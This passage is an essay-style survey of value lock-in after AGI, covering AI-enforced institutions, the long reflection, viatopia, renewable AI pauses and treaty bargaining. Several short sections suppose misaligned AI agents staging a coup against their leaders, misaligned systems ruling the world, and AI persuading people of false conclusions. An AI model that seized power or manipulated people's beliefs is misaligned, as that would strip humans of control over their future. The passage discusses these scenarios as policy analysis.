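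Reflection is harder to protect, because a mind that has learned something can look like one that has drifted. One test for drift in *AGI and Lock-in* is to summarise a well-informed system's conclusions for an earlier copy of it, and check whether that copy is sure the conclusions break a rule it never wanted broken. If Aristotle had founded such an institution, a copy of him that had come to oppose slavery might well have failed this test and been reset, even though it was right about slavery.

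A better test from the same work is whether copies reach different conclusions when they hear the arguments in a different order. This test does not require the founders to have been right about anything. An institution could accept a new moral view if copies with very different experiences all came to hold it, although a persuasive bad argument might convince all of them. Finnveden and his co-authors also raise the possibility that all institutions that reflect seriously would end up with similar values. If so, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different values, and protecting reflection would matter more than choosing the right values at the start.

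### Whether a dominant institution would ever exist

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib object to the starting assumption. They point out that no entity in history has been a dominant institution as *AGI and Lock-in* defines it. They think the important question is how one could arise, which depends more on politics than on technology. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent such dominance, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from AGI in a liberal democracy to a dominant institution.

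No dominant institution has existed so far, but that proves little about whether one could exist after AGI. Such an institution must be able to produce any number of reliably loyal agents, which nobody could do before AGI. A world government of any kind has also been technologically feasible only for a short time.

MacAskill gives a reason to expect one. If AI systems improve AI, growth may speed up as capability increases, and a small lead could become decisive. As an illustration, suppose that each power's capability x grows according to

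dx/dt = x²

and that one power starts 10% ahead.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the leader would stay 10% ahead forever. The example's faster growth can last only for a while, since it soon implies infinite capability. The example also assumes that the follower can't copy or obstruct the leader. Dependence on others could also hold a leader back. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* examines *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and notes that the scenario's leading company never makes a profit. The company would have to keep raising money from investors and lenders, who could impose conditions.

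Goldstein and Salib also doubt that groups with different values would want AI to enforce a compromise, since they already have contracts, elections and legislation. This is convincing within a country, where courts can enforce a contract. Rival nuclear powers have no court above them, so they have more reason to want a treaty enforced by AI, though they might prefer one that expires.

The objection is a serious problem for using such an institution against value erosion. The institution would need close to worldwide dominance to stop every power-maximizer, and free societies would have good reasons to refuse it that much power. The objection is less reassuring about tyranny, because a tyrant would not need free societies' consent. A single country could also use AI to lock in its own values without dominating any other.

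### If alignment fails

The mechanism depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI agents may have goals of their own and come into conflict with the leaders they serve. An institution staffed by such agents would face the same risk of a coup as one staffed by people.

*AGI and Lock-in* replies that lock-in requires only a relatively easy form of alignment. Human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could ban rival AI, which would let it use slow, expensive systems and spend years studying each design. The systems' values would not have to match the founders' exactly. For example, a system that enforced a weapons ban might handle a few odd cases differently than the founders would and still prevent every serious violation.

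This reply assumes that the institution already has control. If developers deploy AGI widely before anyone can align it, there may be no time to align it later. Finnveden and his co-authors think the likely result would be misaligned AI systems ruling the world, not a return to ordinary human politics. That failure would make this remedy impossible, but the danger of lock-in would remain.

Hanson doubts that AI would have stable values even if it were immortal. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he notes that cities, nations and software can all last indefinitely while their values change. This is a good objection to the idea that immortality is enough to keep values stable. It is weaker against an institution that regularly consults exact copies of its original judges, which no city has been able to do. But the copies would still have to apply old values to a changed world.

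### Alien rivals

A dominant institution could not prevent an alien civilization from becoming powerful before the two met. Hanson expects competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so he says that "forever just isn't at issue". *AGI and Lock-in* cites models in which the first sighting of another civilization is probably billions of years away. If defenders had the advantage in space, each civilization could then keep its territory and its values. Otherwise, an institution that had avoided drift by no longer inventing things could be easy to defeat.

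This limit would make little difference to people living under a bad regime in the first billion years, but it matters more to anyone who wants to end competition permanently, because contact with aliens could start it again. After about 150 billion years, cosmic expansion will leave only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies within reach. An institution that controlled all of them by then would never meet another rival.

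### Lasting effects without a dominant institution

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes several ways the future could become fixed without any single institution in control. He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how much is still undecided, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that drop to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

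One cause of value lock-in is the design of new minds. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If parents and companies could choose the values of the beings they created, each generation might reproduce the opinions of the one before. This could happen without anyone planning it, even in a democracy.

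People may also be able to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot or party loyalist could make their faith or loyalty permanent. Others might edit their beliefs under social pressure, to prove that they would never accept views their community found abhorrent. Someone who made themselves always want to obey a teacher would have no reason to reverse the change. If such people lived indefinitely and kept their power, their choices could continue to shape the world.

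If star systems are easy to defend, space settlement could also lock in who holds power, and it could begin soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach.

These routes could lock in values without ending competition. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, asked what would happen if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought one another, and suspected that natural selection would continue among them. If it did, the world's values might erode even if each institution kept its own values perfectly, because the least competitive institutions would disappear.

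## A long reflection and short renewable pauses

The founders of a singleton or an AI-enforced institution have to choose its values before they know whether those values are right. Ord and MacAskill have proposed postponing the choice. A civilization would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable, and only afterwards do anything it could not undo. They call the second stage the long reflection. It is meant to avoid lock-in, but critics think the arrangements that protect it could themselves become permanent.

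### Safety first, philosophy second

Ord's first stage in *The Precipice* is "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low and stays low. It has to stay low because, as *What is existential security?* points out, even a very small constant risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. At 0.1% per century, the chance of disaster would be about 10% over ten thousand years of reflection and above 99.9% over a million years.

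The reflection is the second stage. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with the passage where Ord names it and says that people who had reached safety would have "room to breathe". Ord asks that they be confident about the broad shape of their goal before each step that could lock in much of the future, but they would not have to settle every question before doing anything. His examples of such steps include genetically improving human biology and letting people take on a great variety of new biological forms. In the third stage, humanity acts on what it has learned.

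Estimates of how long a long reflection would take vary widely. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes figures from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to Dai's "thousands or millions of years". MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, collected early statements of the idea, including two interviews with MacAskill. In one, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in the other he suggested perhaps a million years. He thinks such delays are tiny compared with the billions of years humanity might survive. Ten thousand years out of a billion is the same fraction as seven hours out of an 80-year life.

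Christiano has guessed that each year of delay reduces the future's value by about a billionth, so a delay of 10,000 years would reduce it by 0.001%. If that is roughly right, even a slight improvement in humanity's final choices would justify the wait. The serious downsides come from whatever it takes to make everyone wait.

MacAskill would delay space settlement and any attempt to build civilization in one particular direction. He also thinks that even if obedient AI systems ran the economy, it would be "reckless" to tell them to work out what is right and then do it. In the meantime, people could pursue goals that are good on almost every moral view, such as a better understanding of the world and a greater ability to empathise. If some disagreements never went away, different parts of civilization could pursue different goals.

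He also considered dividing the universe into ten billion shares, perhaps a thousand galaxies for each person alive, and letting the owners trade. He thought this would turn out pretty well if someone could enforce it. He worried that many owners might miss the correct moral view, if there is one, but hoped that people with vast amounts of time to think would converge on it.

### Making everyone wait

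If one group launches its space probes in year 50, a verdict that the rest of humanity reaches in year 10,000 will apply only to whatever is left. Agreement at the start does little to prevent this. Suppose 200 governments all sincerely join the reflection, and each has a 0.01% chance per year of changing its mind and doing something irreversible. The chance that at least one does so within a century is

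1 − 0.9999^(200 × 100) ≈ 0.86

and a million-year reflection would contain 10,000 such centuries. The proposal therefore presupposes some power that can stop defectors, including any power-maximizers, who would see everyone else's patience as an opportunity.

Ord hopes this power could be narrow. He is wary of a world government with a single point of control, because it could become totalitarian or lock in bad values. He guesses that safety needs only the "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. But these rules are for reaching the first stage. An authority that protects the reflection can't ignore a peaceful space programme, as it could if it only had to prevent nuclear war.

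In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wants many cultures to coexist and compete by argument, with free speech and fairly free migration, and wants to prevent any one of them from growing strong enough to conquer the rest. Preventing this might even require international rules that limit how populous a country could become. He acknowledges that people would need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the "lock-in paradox." In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that any power that could do all this could also take over. He expects values to converge much faster under a central regulator than under competition, and says MacAskill never considers this risk.

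The population limits also conflict with other parts of the plan. MacAskill treats migration as evidence about which societies are better, since people tend to move towards them. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that the United States and its close allies might already be strong enough to conquer the world. If so, the United States might have to stop immigration as soon as a reflection began, even if that were tomorrow, and people would lose that evidence when they needed it. MacAskill compares the limits to antitrust law, but antitrust law allows a company to be a monopoly and forbids only certain unfair methods of becoming one. A closer analogy would be a rule that lets countries grow by attracting people but not by conquest.

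Ord's first two stages may also be hard to separate. The forum reference article *Long reflection* cites Hanson and Felix Stocker for the objection that making the world safe would require some of the momentous decisions meant for the reflection. For example, creating a global authority to prevent engineered pandemics would settle much about who holds power before the reflection began.

### Hanson's two objections

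Hanson first objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Within a few decades, many small choices in the same direction can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. No one decided that the world should depend on cars, yet that dependence would be very hard to undo. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a few exceptional disasters, and Hanson says such control would deserve the name "world government".

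He also doubts that the reflection would end. People would grow up in a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it the proper way to live. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could block it. For example, if 20 blocs must all agree and each is independently 90% likely to be willing, the chance of agreement is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Later votes would help only if the reluctant blocs changed their minds, and living under the reflection would have made them like it. Stocker asks why people who could sustain a philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

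Some readers replied that Hanson had attacked too strict a version of the reflection. They thought it could allow many changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as it kept searching for the truth and forbade changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how much effort people put in, and that with enough effort and coordination they might reverse anything short of extinction. He is right that the rule must specify how much effort is too much. Forbidding only changes that no effort could undo would allow a world dictatorship, since a revolt might end it. But the limit can't be so low that it rules out building motorways because they would be expensive to remove.

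Others pointed out that static societies have existed before. For tens of thousands of years human technology barely changed, and many people today support movements to slow change or reverse it. This makes a long reflection seem more achievable, but it also lends support to Hanson's prediction that people would never want to leave it.

Another reply was that Hanson wants different things. One reader argued that even a permanent reflection would be better than AI destroying humanity or competition eroding human values. Hanson said he would prefer an unregulated age of em to an eternal reflection. He also had little confidence that the rules people adopted after a century of reflection would improve that age or later ones. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how bad unrestricted competition would be, as does the case for a world government.

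Ord has since described the idea in a way that avoids much of the first objection, in a reply to Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*. Dai argues that more time to think would not be enough, because people are bad at philosophy without realising it, care a great deal about status, and are easily led astray by clever arguments or flattery. He hopes that the slow and rather mysterious process by which people have improved on these failings can continue, as long as nobody gains the power to derail it. Ord replied that this is very close to how he sees the long reflection. He credits philosophy, politics, civil society and religion with great moral improvement over thousands of years, and wants to avoid cutting that off. He is cautious about formalising the process because that might make it more likely to get stuck.

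A messy continuation of history is much easier to imagine than a world of full-time philosophers, and people would be less likely to mistake it for the ideal way to live. But someone would still have to enforce the ban on irreversible steps. Dai also disagrees with Ord, who makes security the first stage and correction the second. He thinks humanity can become secure only after most of the correction is complete, because people as flawed as we are could ruin the process from within or end it early out of overconfidence.

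### Whether people think better without competition

The extra time in a long reflection helps only if argument tends to improve people's values. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether moral progress might be a random walk, in which case people lucky enough to have good values now could lose them by waiting. MacAskill answered that good arguments do influence what people believe, though he thinks their influence is weak.

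A weak but steady influence takes a long time to outweigh random changes. Suppose that each generation, argument moves a society's values 0.1 units in the right direction, while accidents move them 1 unit in a random direction. After n generations, argument has moved them 0.1n units and accidents have typically moved them about √n units, so argument has the larger effect only after about 100 generations.

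| Generations | Years, at 25 per generation | Movement from argument | Typical movement from accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 625 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 40 | 20 |

With these invented numbers, the outcome of a reflection lasting a few centuries would depend mostly on luck, while one lasting 10,000 years would probably end up somewhere better than it began. This assumes that argument keeps pushing in the same direction throughout. If people's standards for judging arguments also drifted, more time would not help.

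*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that values would drift during a long reflection. Hunters who misunderstood their prey went hungry, and firms that misjudge their customers lose money. These pressures reward open-mindedness and careful logic, which people can then apply to ethics. Without such pressures, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or showed loyalty to a group. The paper cites Japan's long period of isolation, which it says produced no great advance. It also argues that without growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense. They would put their effort into politics, where moral arguments are useful, and write propaganda that always concluded they deserved more.

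A single isolated country is weak evidence, and the pressures of war and business have also rewarded useful falsehoods. The argument is most convincing for factual reasoning, where people quickly find out when they are wrong. Competition discourages a moral mistake only if the mistake also puts people at a competitive disadvantage. Slavery, for example, was profitable, so market pressure did little to show slave-owners that it was wrong.

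Christiano has proposed a way to keep some competition while protecting deliberation from it. Suppose Alice and Bob compete for influence and also want to work out what they value. They could stop competing until they had finished thinking, but they would have to halt any economic activity that might later give one of them an advantage. Instead, each could have an AI system compete on their behalf by earning money and providing protection. Once Alice knew what she wanted, she could tell her system how to use the influence it had gained. Because the AI systems would do the competing, the pressure to win would not change Alice's values.

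The proposal relies on the strategy-stealing assumption and requires AI systems that reliably serve their owners. If the systems were misaligned, the pressure would be worse than before, because the best way for Alice to compete might be to give power to systems that would eventually compete with her. Christiano also admits that persuasion is hard to classify. Alice and Bob need to learn from each other, but each also has a reason to manipulate the other, and to become smarter faster to do it better. The balance of power would also keep changing while they talked. Early on, when neither knows who will win, both would gladly promise to treat the loser well. If they talk slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, one may already have won before they agree on anything, and the winner has less reason to promise.

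Christiano is uneasy about removing competition, because at present it weeds out some bad thinking. A community that reasons terribly normally loses ground to others, but under his proposal it would keep its resources however foolish it became. Dai pressed this point in the comments, arguing that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest. People also use beliefs, like clothes, to signal things about themselves, so without outside pressure those standards might change as arbitrarily as fashion.

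Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent backsliding. He guessed that bad deliberation would lose about 20% of the future's potential value. Half of that loss would come from errors that the wisest people alive could avoid, and competition might prevent about half of those. On his figures, competition would save about 5% of the future's potential value by disciplining thought, a modest benefit to set against the risk of value erosion. Dai thought the total loss could easily exceed 50%. Neither had a way to measure it, but even Dai's larger figure does not favour unrestricted competition unless competition would prevent much of the loss. Christiano suggests, as one compromise, keeping the safer kinds of competition, so that states try to be the best place to live but do not fight wars.

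### The growth dilemma

Goldstein and Salib object that a long reflection is either illiberal or nothing new. Liberal societies produce growth, and growth changes everything around it. At 3% a year, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. To spend those 200 years preparing for such a change, people would first have to prevent it, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. If reflection is compatible with growth, liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries. People keep revising what they consider valuable through elections, markets and public debate, and Goldstein and Salib ask what new process the proposal would add.

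The first half of the dilemma applies mainly to the next few centuries. Growth of 3% a year for 10,000 years would multiply the economy by about 10^128, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth at anything like today's rate will therefore end early in a reflection of that length, even if nobody forbids it. MacAskill's 2018 version also begins after humanity has gained far greater technological power than it has now, by which time much of the growth would have happened. The reflection would not cover that dangerous period of rapid change, and competition might already have decided whose values counted before it began.

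A more modest long reflection than the one critics attack would add a short list of forbidden actions to what liberal societies do now. These societies debate what is valuable, but they also let people act on their current answers, so a private company that could claim a star system would not have to wait for the debate to finish. Goldstein and Salib would let the company go ahead. They favour giving out property rights in space and letting markets reallocate them, because trade moves resources to those who value them most. But if star systems are easy to defend, an owner who never wants to trade can keep one indefinitely. A society could postpone such claims and remain liberal in every other respect, much as it might protect a nature reserve.

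Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, might remove the need for delay. Goldstein and Salib describe a version in which an AI does the reflecting and could complete the equivalent of millions of years of human thought in an hour. Its conclusions might be very different from what people believe, and forcing everyone to obey them would be illiberal. The AI could instead argue for them in public like anyone else, but Goldstein and Salib suspect this might have little effect because the AI could struggle to convince people.

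MacAskill's 2018 answer was close to the liberal option. AI systems would supply arguments, and perhaps new experiences that bear on moral questions, while people made the judgments. Control might pass gradually to the AI systems over a very long time. But these systems might persuade people too easily. If they could convince people of false conclusions as readily as true ones, public debate would offer little protection, and the result would be much the same as if people obeyed the AI systems.

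Reflecting faster also doesn't settle how to reflect. A commenter on Dai's post noted that two minds, however intelligent, may end up with different values if one reads world history first and the other starts with philosophy. People also discover some mistakes only through experience, as when someone trains for ten years to become a doctor and finds in the first month of work that they hate it. An AI could run many versions of the process and compare them, but someone would still have to decide what to do if the results differed.

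### Viatopia and its threshold

MacAskill has since proposed a broader target in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia, meaning "by way of this place", is a stage at which society may not yet know what the best future would be, but is on track to reach one nearly as good. He compares it to high ground that lost travellers would climb to look around, even if they don't yet know where they should go. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but others might involve much less waiting because superintelligence could speed up the thinking.

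MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians try to design the ideal society, and their past attempts look appalling to later generations. The opposite approach is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this fails when many huge problems arrive together, because it gives no way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war and other negative-sum competition. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible and let better arguments win over time.

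One item on the list is enough stability to keep anyone from easily overturning the rest. This brings back the lock-in paradox, since a society that protects its methods of deliberation also protects any mistakes in them. A reader of the essay suggested that people should never settle on a final answer, and should aim for a society that keeps improving. That would protect the ability to correct errors, but the ban on final answers would itself have to be permanent.

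A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines "on track" with a threshold. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. That outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a very well-informed observer would judge it today.

Goldstein and Salib use an example to ask whether anyone should aim for such a threshold. A small group with good morals could try to seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The attempt would have a 20% chance of success, and success would produce a society worth 50% of the maximum. Keeping markets and democracy instead would certainly produce a society worth 45%. The table counts a failed seizure as worth nothing and adds their variant in which keeping markets and democracy produces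 a society worth only 15%.

| Strategy | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value | Chance of a viatopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize power | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Stay liberal | 100% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Stay liberal, weaker case | 100% | 15% | 15% | 0% |

Someone who wanted to maximise the chance of reaching a viatopia would choose the seizure, even though its expected value is 35 percentage points lower than that of the first liberal path and 5 points lower than that of the second, weaker one. The seizure would need a success rate above 90% to have a higher expected value than the first path, and above 30% to have a higher one than the second. Both thresholds would rise if a failed coup left behind a brutal regime.

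The example refutes the strategy of maximising the chance of crossing the threshold, but MacAskill's definition does not require that strategy and is itself stated in terms of expected value. By that measure, a society about to attempt the seizure scores 10% and is further from viatopia than the liberal society at 45%. MacAskill also counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so people who think a dictator's route to power taints everything that follows can say that the seizure never leads to a near-best outcome. Goldstein and Salib are right, though, that the 50% line adds nothing to a choice between strategies, because moving a society from 45% to 50% is worth the same as moving it from 40% to 45%, even though only the first creates a viatopia.

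### Pausing for a month at a time

MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) suggests a way to begin a long reflection without committing to centuries of delay. If AI starts to improve very quickly, the leading country could pause its most advanced AI development for one month. Its leaders might then decide that they need another month, and then a few more. Each decision would draw on what they had just learned and on better AI advice than anyone has now.

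His other example is a global constitutional convention. Once developers had built aligned human-level AI, the leading country would invite representatives of every country and give them a month to write a constitution for the new era. They would have to settle questions such as who owns resources in space and what rights AI systems have. If a month was too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. The process might take months, or thousands of years if people did all the thinking themselves.

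This fits Hanson's concession that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for limited times. It also gives nobody a mandate to hold society still for ten thousand years. It could still lead to a long pause, but only if people agree to longer and longer terms. If leaders vote every month and have a 90% chance of renewing each time, the pause will last ten months on average and almost certainly won't reach 20 years. If each renewal instead lasts twice as long as the term before it, starting from one month, seven renewals are enough to pass 21 years. With the same 90% chance each time, the chance of getting that far is 0.9^7, or about 48%.

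In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks at least one of the risks from AI will probably remain unacceptably high without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. One candidate is the mistreatment of AI systems, since preventing it may require a good understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have sought for a very long time. A one-month pause would help with this only if it were renewed many times.

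MacAskill thinks the leading country could pause alone and stay ahead, which would avoid the need for a world authority at the start. The size of its lead limits how long it can pause. If a country is three months ahead, a one-month pause renewed twice will use up its lead, assuming its rivals keep working at the same pace. To pause longer without falling behind, it would have to persuade or force them to stop, and power-maximizers would keep going for as long as they could.

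A commenter sympathetic to the plan warned that people who want faster AI progress would see a one-month pause as a slippery slope to an indefinite one. They would be right, since MacAskill presents the possibility of extension as the main benefit. Honest advocates would have to say so, which may make it harder to win support for the first month.

### Two spirals that start the same way

MacAskill introduces the renewable pause as the good version of a danger he calls lock-in escape velocity. In his example, the leaders of a world government first secure their power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will rule for another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty. They don't need a plan to rule forever at the start, or the technology to do it. They can also lock in more over time, starting with their own positions and moving on to particular laws and values.

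The word "velocity" suggests a precise condition. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each successive term. Because the terms double in length, they have about a 35% chance of lasting through ten terms, which add up to more than 10,000 years. They would still lose power eventually. Now suppose that they use each term to halve the risk in the next, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on. The chance that they never lose power is

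0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

The first term is equally risky in both cases. The second group of leaders reaches escape velocity because the risk falls fast enough that the total remaining risk is finite.

A pause that people keep renewing for longer terms follows the same pattern as a bad spiral in which rulers' power helps them get more power. One commenter thought the two differed in motive. The rulers want the same thing throughout, while people who extend a pause may change their aims as they deliberate, and have no obvious reason to keep extending it unless further thought shows that it is worthwhile. The commenter added that a world with constitutions lasting a month, then a year, then longer could equally be sliding into lock-in.

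Motives are a poor guide, because people entrenching themselves often believe they are protecting something important. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that people would be tempted to stay in power because it helps to protect whatever they value, and stepping down might seem reckless if fascists could take over later. A fascist would reason the same way about liberals. Rapid AI progress would also supply good excuses, since widespread surveillance might protect the public from home-made bioweapons and the government from its opponents.

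A more informative test is whether ending the arrangement becomes harder over time. In a good spiral, people who changed their minds in the tenth term could stop as easily as in the first, and the pause would continue only because they still found the reasons for it convincing. In a bad spiral, each term gives those in charge new ways to secure the next. A good spiral can turn bad without anyone's motives changing. For example, inspectors looking for secret AI projects need access to computers and private messages, which would also let them see who was campaigning to end the pause.

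The rule for renewal matters too. Hanson's endless reflection continues unless everyone agrees to stop, whereas MacAskill's pause expires unless it is renewed. If all 20 blocs in the earlier example had to approve each renewal, and each was independently 90% likely to do so, the pause would have only a 12% chance of being renewed at the first vote. Requiring unanimity protects against a permanent pause, but it lets a single bloc that wants to race end the pause for everyone. A simple majority would renew it almost every time, but someone would then have to make the outvoted blocs comply.

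If the leading country alone decides whether to extend a pause that also binds its rivals, each renewal preserves its lead, so it has a reason to renew even when there is nothing left to reflect on. A renewal would be better evidence that the delay was worthwhile if the decision belonged to those with the least to gain from delay, but the leader would be less likely to accept that arrangement.

MacAskill's example of lasting influence shows how hard the two spirals can be to tell apart. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries. He suggests those values could persist for an extremely long time if the country won the race to superintelligence and AGI then enforced institutions built on them. The founders provided a way to amend the constitution, but people who profited from slavery had enough votes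 to block abolition, and ending slavery took a civil war. If perfectly loyal AI systems had been enforcing the original text, opponents of slavery could only have waited until they had enough votes to amend it.

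## Agreements among many powers and strong defences

A world government, a dominant AI institution and a long reflection all need an authority that can make everyone comply, but two of Assadi's three conditions do not. Independent powers could hold one another to an agreement, or each could have defences strong enough that it would not need one. Assadi thinks promoting agreements may be more promising than promoting world government.

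### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight when war costs both sides something. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking everything. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. More generally, suppose that A would win a war with probability p, and that the war would cost A and B the equivalent of shares a and b of the prize. Both prefer a deal to war if A's share x satisfies

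p − a < x < p + b

A deal that both sides prefer to fighting exists as long as fighting causes losses, neither side likes taking risks for their own sake, and they can divide what is in dispute. A power-maximizer that valued the struggle itself would count fighting as a gain. If it gained more than its rival lost, no deal would satisfy both.

Some prizes seem impossible to split, such as the Spanish throne, which France and Prussia quarrelled over before their war of 1870. Fearon thinks such cases rarely explain a war, because states can pay compensation or draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that the underlying problem is commitment, since rivals could draw lots for a throne if each trusted the loser to accept the result.

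Fearon has two better explanations, private information and the inability to make binding promises. Leaders know more than their rivals about their own armies and determination, and have a reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal. If both states in the example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Talking does not help much, because a weak state can say whatever a strong one would. In Fearon's mathematical model, letting a state announce its position before the bargaining does not change the risk of war. States can show that they are serious by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but that may start the war.

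### A contest that one side would win 60% of the time

Binding promises matter even when neither side has secrets. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of territory, and a war would do each of them damage equivalent to losing 10. By the formula above, both prefer any deal that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 units to war, so a 60–40 split looks reasonable.

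But territory also supplies soldiers and industry. Suppose holding 60 units would raise the stronger country's chance of winning a later war to 80%. It could then demand up to 90 units, because the weaker country could expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from fighting. The weaker country can expect 40 − 10 = 30 from fighting now. If it thinks the new demand will come soon, it does better by fighting now, even if the stronger country means to stop at 60.

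In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because its leaders expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A country that grows stronger in any other way also has trouble convincing others that it won't use its new strength to demand more. German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk war partly because Russia's military power was growing, and Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint later. A country whose AI was improving much faster than everyone else's would also find it hard to reassure its rivals.

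Fearon describes some ways out. Rivals can trade territory in steps so small that no single transfer changes the balance much. A rising power can also give away some of its new strength, as European states sometimes did when they conquered territory and let their rivals make matching gains.

Deals are harder to make when striking first brings an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most prefer to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future cooperation doesn't restrain them, because the victim can't retaliate. The table applies his analysis to the 60% contest, again assuming that each side loses 10 by fighting.

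| | Stronger country's chance if it attacks first | Its chance if the weaker country attacks first | Share for the stronger country that neither would attack to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first helps | 75% | 45% | None |
| Neither helps | 60% | 60% | 50 to 70 |
| Defending helps | 45% | 75% | 35 to 85 |

In the first row, the stronger country needs at least 75 − 10 = 65 units to refrain from attacking, and the weaker one needs at least 55 − 10 = 45. Together they need 110, which is more than there is to divide. Better defences allow many more deals that both sides can keep, so the two remedies in this section support each other. A treaty to settle space slowly may resemble the first row, since whoever broke it first might gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

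### A fishery in Turkey and the ozone layer

Countries and communities sometimes keep agreements without a higher authority. *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), begins with the biologist Garrett Hardin's argument that people who share a resource will ruin it. Ostrom presents it as a game between two herders who share a pasture, with the same structure as the race between two civilizations described earlier. Each herder does better by adding animals, whatever the other does, and some writers concluded that only a coercive state could save the pasture. Ostrom objected that this reasoning treats herders like prisoners who cannot change the rules of their game.

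The fishers of Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, changed the rules they fished by. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file updated in 2025, describes about 100 fishermen with 45 small boats in the late 1970s. From 1960 on, growing numbers of them had crowded into the best sites and set their nets so close together that they cut off one another's fish. It took them about 15 years to work out a solution. Every September they met in a coffee house, listed the people who wanted to fish and the sites available, and drew lots for the sites. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, when the fish turned back and the boats began moving west, so that everyone got a turn at the best sites.

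The fishers left a copy of the agreement with the mayor and the local police, but it was not legally binding. They enforced it themselves through social pressure and occasional threats of violence.

Kaivanto (2018) uses game theory to explain why such lotteries are fair and increase the total value of the catch. The key idea is a correlated equilibrium, in which everyone follows a shared random signal because nobody gains by ignoring it while the others obey. Suppose one site is worth 10 and another 4, but two boats at the better site would tangle their nets and get only 2 each. The boat that draws the worse site accepts the draw because it gets 4 there and would get only 2 at the better site.

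This makes Alanya a weaker precedent than it first appears. A herder in Hardin's pasture gains by cheating even when the other keeps the bargain, and so does a country that arms in secret. Alanya's fishers could also easily see who was at which site. Even so, fishers elsewhere in Turkey, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, failed to establish effective rules. Researchers have found no record of how the Alanya system has fared since the 1980s, though Assadi notes that Swiss and Japanese farmers have managed common land without the state for centuries.

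The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better precedent for global agreement. Countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. But these chemicals were mainly useful in products such as refrigerators and spray cans, and industry found substitutes. A country that kept using them would not have grown powerful enough to threaten the rest. A treaty against value erosion would have to ban the practices that do give a country an advantage.

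### Deposits, proofs and jointly built machines

Assadi collects several devices that might make such a treaty more credible. One, from Jon Hovi and colleagues, would have countries that sign an environmental treaty deposit large sums in advance and lose the money if they cheat. Nobody would then have to collect a fine from a government that had already broken its word. A deposit D deters cheating if

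q × D > G

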